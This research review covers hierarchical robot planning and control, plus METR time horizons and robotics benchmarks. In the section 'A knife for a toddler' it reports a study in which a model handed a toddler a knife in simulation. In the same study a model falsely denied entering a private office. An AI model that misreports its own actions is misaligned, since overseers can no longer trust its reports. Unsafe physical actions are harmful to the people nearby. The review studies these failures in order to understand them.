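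*Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, with more than 470,000 simulated attempts. One experiment used RoboMME, a set of 16 tasks that require memory, such as recalling where an object was hidden. Each row covers 800 attempts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the planner in every row except the last.

| What the planner passed down | Success |
|---|---|
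| Gripper positions | 13.1% |
| Key gripper positions, joined by a motion planner | 17.3% |
| A sentence to a VLA | 34.0% |
| A sentence and a point marked on the image | 51.9% |
| No planner, only a VLA with memory | 46.5% |

A planner that passed only sentences did worse than no planner. To find out why, Lai and colleagues replaced its requests with correct ones from the simulator. Correct sentences raised success only to 49.6%, but adding a single marked point to each raised it to 83.1%. With the planner's own sentences and points, success was 51.9%, and the gap between that and 83.1% comes from the planner's mistakes. Each version used a VLA trained for its kind of request, so the sentence version wasn't handicapped by an unfamiliar format.

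Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, reached a similar result with one family of models and three kinds of plan. Plans given as marks on the image, such as boxes and paths, or as a predicted future image generally worked better than plans in words. The policies were also better at carrying out these visual plans.

The planning level can pass down more than one form of command. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model to accept several kinds of command. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) combines written subgoals with pictures of key moments. The method generates the whole plan from the first camera image and reuses it, so the plan itself doesn't change if someone moves an object.

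### Plans that the control level ignores

A latent vector can in principle contain anything a sentence can, plus details that have no name. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared plans in the two forms by sending them to the same simulated policy. The robot faced two cubes, and the planner requested one of them. The score measured how much the robot's choice changed when the request changed, from 0 if the request had no effect to 1 if the robot always followed it. Vectors scored 0.54 and sentences 0.02.

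However, the robot was clumsier with the vectors and succeeded 33% of the time overall, compared with 50% with sentences. The result also applies to one way of training on sentences, in scenes that the team built to be ambiguous, and other VLAs follow words much better.

The more general finding concerns when a plan has any effect at all. Cercola and colleagues measure how much of the decision the control level could already guess from its other inputs:

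$$R = 1 - \frac{H(y \mid c)}{\ln m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of equally common choices, and $H(y \mid c)$ is the average surprise of a small network that predicts the choice $y$ from those inputs $c$. With two cups and no clue which one to take, $H$ is $\ln 2$ and $R$ is 0. If the inputs point to a cup that is chosen 88% of the time, and the network gives that cup 88% probability, $H$ is about 0.37 and $R$ is about 0.47.

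In one set of demonstrations, $R$ was 0.47 and the plan had little influence, scoring 0.19. When the team replaced these demonstrations with pairs in which the robot made different choices in the same scene, $R$ fell to 0 and the plan's influence rose to 0.65. If every recording that shows a cup and a spout ends with the cup under the spout, a VLA can learn to put it there regardless of the plan.

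*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes the same problem in two-level VLAs. The control level usually receives image and instruction features along with the plan, so ordinary training doesn't force it to use the plan.

Too little variety in the instructions has a similar effect. When Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, the success rate of the whole two-level system fell from 73.3% to 32.0% because the VLA responded less well to other commands. Making the planner eight times as large made no consistent difference.

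### Code, and steering from images

Code can contain the other forms, because a program can call a VLA with a sentence, mark a point, or move the gripper directly. The best option depends on the model that writes the program. Lai and colleagues tested this on tasks with moved objects or changed goals, where the VLA alone succeeded 28.4% of the time.

| Model that wrote the code | Movement functions only | With a VLA it could also call |
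|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.8% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.9% | 48.4% |

Programs that only move the gripper need accurate distances. When Lai and colleagues replaced camera depth with estimates from a single image, those programs lost about 30 points and programs that called a VLA lost about 10. A VLA can use visual feedback to correct small position errors as it moves.

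The same study compared free-form code with structured templates, such as a symbolic planning language or a list of condition-action rules. Making the planner fill in a template raised Flash's success by 7.6 points on average, but lowered Sonnet's by 5.9 and Opus's by 3.0.

Toropov tested GPT-6 Astra in three roles on a real two-armed robot, with the same motor controller each time. The simpler test was to put one object in one container, and the harder one was to pick a named object out of three and put it in the right one of two containers. When Astra chose among predefined motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of the simpler scenes. When it wrote a conventional program to detect the objects, build a 3D scene and plan a path, the program succeeded in 60% of the simpler scenes and 30% of the harder ones. When Astra steered the arms from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of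 the harder scenes, at about $5 an attempt.

Each test had only 20 scenes, so 90% means 18 successes. The true success rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%, compared with about 15% to 52% for the conventional program. The gap is too large to be chance, but one company set up all three roles on one robot. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells datasets and ranks AI models, so it has a commercial interest in such tests. The result doesn't obviously favour a seller of data, though, because Astra needed no robot recordings.

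The conventional program was good at finding the right object. It failed mostly on unusual shapes such as clamps, because the code had to anticipate every case. A list of predefined motions has the same weakness, but worse.

Toropov's result seems to contradict that of Lai and colleagues, who had Flash, Sonnet and Opus output gripper positions for three two-armed tasks in RoboDojo. Each model succeeded in at most 3.3% of attempts. However, Lai and colleagues did not include Astra in that comparison, and putting an object in a container is easier than many RoboDojo tasks. Running Astra in their test would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

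### How the planner learns that a step failed

The planner also needs feedback on what happened. If the cup slips out of the gripper on the way to the spout, a planner that assumes success will still issue the command to pour. Inner Monologue addressed this early on with text updates, while newer planners such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 use video. According to Google's *Video understanding*, that model can find the moment when an event happens and sort a task's progress into five brackets of 20 percentage points. These brackets are precise enough for tracking a table being cleared, but not for filling a cup, because a cup in the top bracket could be nearly full or overflowing.

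Hu and colleagues treat the two-level robot as an agent with options. Each sentence starts an option, and a termination rule returns control to the planner. They compared three termination rules in simulation. On long tasks, a success detector scored 57.4%, a fixed 8-second timer 52.4%, and a planner that predicted each step's duration in advance 43.5%. The detector's lead over the timer is uncertain, because Hu and colleagues report 58.2% for what appears to be the same timer setup in another experiment. The detector also had access to the simulator's internal state, which no real robot has.

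When the detector wrongly reported success in 10% of checks, performance did not suffer, but at higher rates it dropped sharply, probably because the planner moved on to the next step too early. Missed successes did less harm, since the next check usually caught them. A detector that misses half the time at random misses four times in a row only about 6% of the time, but a real detector whose view is blocked by the cup may miss every time.

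The planner's information about the scene matters as much as the timing. Success on long tasks was 38.8% when the planner received only the camera image, 47.9% when it also received a description based on the objects' positions in the image, and 52.4% when the description included which objects were touching. Adding a summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task raised success from 52.4% to 60.0%, because the summary showed which commands the VLA carried out well. SayCan got similar information from its value functions.

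With these choices combined, the two-level system reached 67.1% on long tasks, compared with 40.6% for a simple hierarchy and 25.3% for the VLA alone. On a real robot, with no access to hidden information, the three versions placed 12, 9 and 3 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly.

How often should the planner be called? With a fixed timer, Hu and colleagues recommend every 4 to 8 seconds. Longer gaps waste time after a failure, and shorter ones add computing cost for little gain. Their study did not treat delay as important, but on a real robot it can be. If the robot issues $S$ commands at a rate $f$ and spends $T$ seconds waiting for the planner, its effective rate is

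$$f_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S}{S/f + T}$$

A robot takes 25 seconds to execute 500 commands at 20 per second. If the robot waits for 11 planner calls of 5 seconds each, the task takes 55 seconds longer and the average rate falls to about 6 commands per second. Lai and colleagues measured rates of 3 to 6 commands per second for planners that issued a new request every 48 commands.

Their solution is to check often and call the planner rarely. The planner writes a program before the task, and the program checks whether the gripper still holds the cup and tries again if it doesn't. After eight rounds of revision on practice attempts, Opus's programs succeeded in 89.7% of RoboMME attempts without calling the planner, compared with 50.0% for the VLA alone.

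When a failure occurs that the program can't handle, an automatic check can call the planner. Letting the planner replace the program with a new, untested one caused more attempts to fail than it saved. Letting the planner choose one recovery step at a time, with a new image after each step, worked as well on long kitchen tasks as calling it for every subgoal, and used 42% fewer tokens. More than half of the attempts never needed this help.

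### Training the levels together or apart

The choice of interface largely determines how the levels can learn. In simplified form, the two training objectives are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{apart}} = -\log \pi_{\text{high}}(z^* \mid I, \ell) - \log \pi_{\text{low}}(A \mid I, q, z^*)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = -\log \pi_{\text{low}}\big(A \mid I, q, g(I, \ell)\big)$$

Here $z^*$ is a label for the correct request at that moment, such as a sentence or a path, and $g$ is a planning network that outputs a vector. Training the planner and controller separately requires these labels, but the first term of that objective contains no motor commands, so the planner can learn from video and simulation, as in HAMSTER. Joint training, which Helix and GR00T N1 use, requires no labels, but every training example must include the robot's motor commands.

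Separate training also creates a mismatch. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), the control level learns from correct instructions but receives generated ones when the robot runs. If the planner draws the path 3 cm to the left of the spout, a policy that has only seen correct paths may follow it anyway. Joint training exposes the control level to the planner's actual output, but the models can no longer be replaced one at a time, because the vector may have no meaning outside that pair of networks.

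Gao and colleagues found that separate models generally matched or beat a single network that both planned and acted, though they were slower to train and run. The separate control level also received extra image and language features from pretrained models, which may explain part of its advantage. The results may not apply to designs like Helix, which join two networks with a vector instead of using a single network.

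A decisive experiment would compare three versions of the same planner and control networks, using the same set of robot recordings. The first would train the two levels separately, with the planner passing drawn paths to the controller. The second would train them jointly, with the planner passing a vector. The third would begin with separate training and finish with joint training, keeping the path labels throughout. Each version would train on 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of robot data, and the two that use paths would train both with and without extra video. The tests would be long tasks in unfamiliar kitchens, including scenes with two similar cups where only the planner has information about which one the user wants.

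If separate training did better with 10 hours of robot data and joint training did better with 1,000, the choice between them would depend mainly on how much robot data a laboratory has. If joint training did better even with 10 hours, the mismatch would hurt performance more than the extra video helped. If the jointly trained robot picked the same cup whatever vector the planner sent, it would in practice be a flat agent, however well it scored on the other tasks.

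## Whether long-horizon skill on computers carries over to physical tasks

General models can write a plan for making tea, and on computers they now finish tasks that would take a person days. If that skill carried over to controlling a robot, a large part of the problem of combining low-level perception with long-horizon planning would be solved.

Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that long-horizon skill on computers carries over to physical tasks. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He explained this by evolution, as Brooks did two years later, and argued that people find abstract thought hard because it is a recent trick they are not yet good at. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec compared calculation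 to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which appear only when the water is calm. A computer can calculate without the pool, since "ripples are safer in a shallow pan", but a robot that makes tea also needs the pool, which here stands for the older skills of perception and movement.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need, regardless of how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

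1. Collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. Pay experienced professionals to do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. Where there are no reliable times, use an expert's estimate.
3. Let the model try each task six times.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time $t$.
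5. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon, $h$.

The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 0.8, the model completes half of all 40-hour tasks, 80% of 7-hour tasks and 99% of 10-minute tasks. Ten minutes is about as long as making tea, but none of METR's tasks requires hands.

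GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but this doesn't mean it had an even chance on each task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the figure would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR published its latest update on November 20, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of 131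 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more had measured human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in those times would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

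Equal ratios of task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to the full title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

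### Paid work and judgment

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, though Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects.

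Models do worse when nobody can easily check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

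Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

AI systems still can't fully handle long-horizon planning, even on computers. But they mostly lack judgment about open-ended work, such as which research direction to pursue. Making tea needs little of that judgment, because the steps are familiar and anyone can tell whether the tea is ready.

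### How agents keep a long job on course

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a week-long job produces far more than that. An agent therefore keeps notes in files on the plan, what is done and what has failed, and rereads them later. It also hands parts of the job to sub-agents, which are copies of the model or other models, and each sends back a short report. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model directing and evaluating sub-agents, and staying coherent over billions of tokens in one thread.

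This is a hierarchy, although nobody built levels into the network. A lead agent that asks a sub-agent to make the login page work is treating thousands of small actions as one step, which is temporal abstraction. Its notes are a form of state abstraction because they leave out nearly everything that happened.

Tests stop mistakes from piling up. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The job then succeeds 37% of the time. If tests catch nine in ten mistakes and the agent fixes those, each step is right 99.9% of the time and the job succeeds 90% of the time. A robot's control level uses new camera images to catch and correct mistakes in the same way, but an image is much harder to interpret than a failed test.

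### Why digital work is more forgiving

An agent on a computer can read the state of its work exactly. A file contains the same characters each time the agent opens it, and an error message often gives the line that failed. A robot making tea has to work out from camera images whether the lid is fully closed or resting on its rim.

Most digital mistakes are also reversible. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so an agent that breaks something can restore a working one. Ten sub-agents can each try a different repair on a separate copy, and the lead agent can keep the best one. A robot handling a kettle can't make copies of it to test different actions, and it can't undo a spill.

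Finally, a file stays the same while a model thinks, but a moving robot's situation keeps changing. Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested a dozen general models on robots, most of them simulated, in *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026). Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second, but the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. The team paused the simulator between decisions because the models would otherwise have failed from slowness alone.

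METR tends to choose tasks that meet these conditions, and it reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. The horizon of a working week therefore comes from tasks that are unusually well suited to AI agents.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

On November 25, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a preview of AA-Robotics-Sim, which tests general models on ten household and light industrial tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the test. Each model writes and runs code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, the model gets five practice attempts and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. An attempt scores 100 for full success and less for partial progress.

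| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Success varied sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package, and most models played a full melody on a toy piano in most attempts. Astra never failed at the piano, at adding a number on an abacus, or at fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, and those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

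The cramped space around a dishwasher rack and the way cloth changes shape in the hand are more likely to explain this than plan length or precision alone, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. The dishwasher task is to move one dish from a table to the rack, which takes a plan of about two lines, and the models do well at playing a melody, which takes more steps. Astra also seated the conveyor part every time, which requires precision.

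Robots can handle objects reliably when a trained policy moves the arm, as in the Mercedes-Benz trial. In the dishwasher task, the model had to produce the movements with its own code after five practice attempts.

### A knife for a toddler

A model can also give the right answer in text and fail to act on it when controlling a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but did much worse when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

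The team found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. A written scenario states that there is a toddler and that the object is a knife, but the robot's model has to find both facts in the scene and connect them before it acts. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do this.

Poor perception can't explain all of the study's results. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs in which it knew or suspected that it had. A planner that relied on such a denial would base its next steps on false information.

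### Poor eyesight or a missing link

The physical failures could mean that general models still have poor vision, in which case more training on images, video and robot scenes should close the gap. They could also mean that the link between the levels is missing, which better vision alone would not fix. The model would then have no reliable way to turn its knowledge of a scene into requests that a particular body can carry out, or to learn which requests those are.

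The tests by Berman and colleagues give some support to each explanation, although the models they tested are now several months old. In one test, a model steered a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The team gave it a cursor, a small red X that it could move over the gripper's camera image to identify the object at that point and measure its distance. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 32% of attempts, up from 6%. In tests with walking robots, a compass reading in degrees helped every model. Both results suggest that the models lacked basic spatial information.

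Newer models also get more out of images. Older Claude models did better when detailed written descriptions replaced the camera images, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out. That fits the rapid rise in RoboDojo scores between September and November.

However, neither depth maps nor labelled outlines of objects reliably helped, even though they contain much of the information the cursor provides. One difference is that the cursor and the compass give the model a number it can use in its next command, such as a distance to move or an angle to turn. They may have helped by connecting perception to movement rather than by improving perception itself.

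Two models failed in different ways when controlling a real four-legged robot. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and headed for the glass, which is a failure of perception. Opus 4.6 correctly recognised a small bin ahead but misjudged where it was relative to the robot's body. It reasoned that the bin was out of the way because it was to the left of a mark at the centre of its view, and then walked into it.

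Another test removed the camera. The model received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved. Most models struggled at first, though Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after twenty practice runs. Poor visual perception can't explain these failures. But without a camera, the robot can't correct the small drift that each command adds, so even a good planner might fail on a long course.

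The team also had the models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct, with the option to accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. On 40 tasks familiar to the VLA, every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview overrode it too often, including in cases where the VLA would have succeeded. On three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The model could add useful ability, but it did not identify when to leave the VLA alone, which is the kind of information SayCan's value functions supplied.

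Giving the models more time to reason made little difference to most of these results, which is further evidence that planning wasn't the main obstacle. But newer models were better at both seeing and supervising the VLA. General training may be building the link between levels along with other skills, so rising scores don't show which of the two explanations is right.

### A test that would separate them

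A better test would keep the model fixed and supply one missing piece at a time. The dishwasher task suits this because nearly every attempt fails and the plan is too short to explain the failures.

| What the model receives | If poor perception is the obstacle | If the link is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images, plus the exact positions of the dish, rack and hands as text | Success rises sharply | Little change |
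| Camera images only, plus a trained policy that estimates its chance of carrying out each request | Little change | Success rises sharply |

Neither change fully isolates one ability. A list of exact positions could also help the model relate what it sees to its own body, as the cursor may have done. The researchers could therefore supply the positions once as places in the camera image with a depth, and once as distances from the robot's hand. If only the distances helped, the model could see the dish but couldn't relate it to its own body. A trained policy can correct small errors by sight and so hide some of the model's misperception, so it should move exactly to the position the model specifies.

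Similar experiments on other systems suggest that both explanations are partly right. Hu and colleagues' planner did better when it was given written descriptions of the scene, and Lai and colleagues' system did better when correct requests replaced the planner's own. Lai and colleagues' result doesn't show whether the planner made bad requests because it misread the scene.

Researchers could test the knife case the same way, by running the toddler scenario again with a text list of the people and objects in the room alongside the camera images. If Haiku 5.5 then stopped bringing the knife, it had misread the scene. If it still brought the knife, its good judgment in text had not carried over to the robot's actions, and training it to see better would not make the robot safe.
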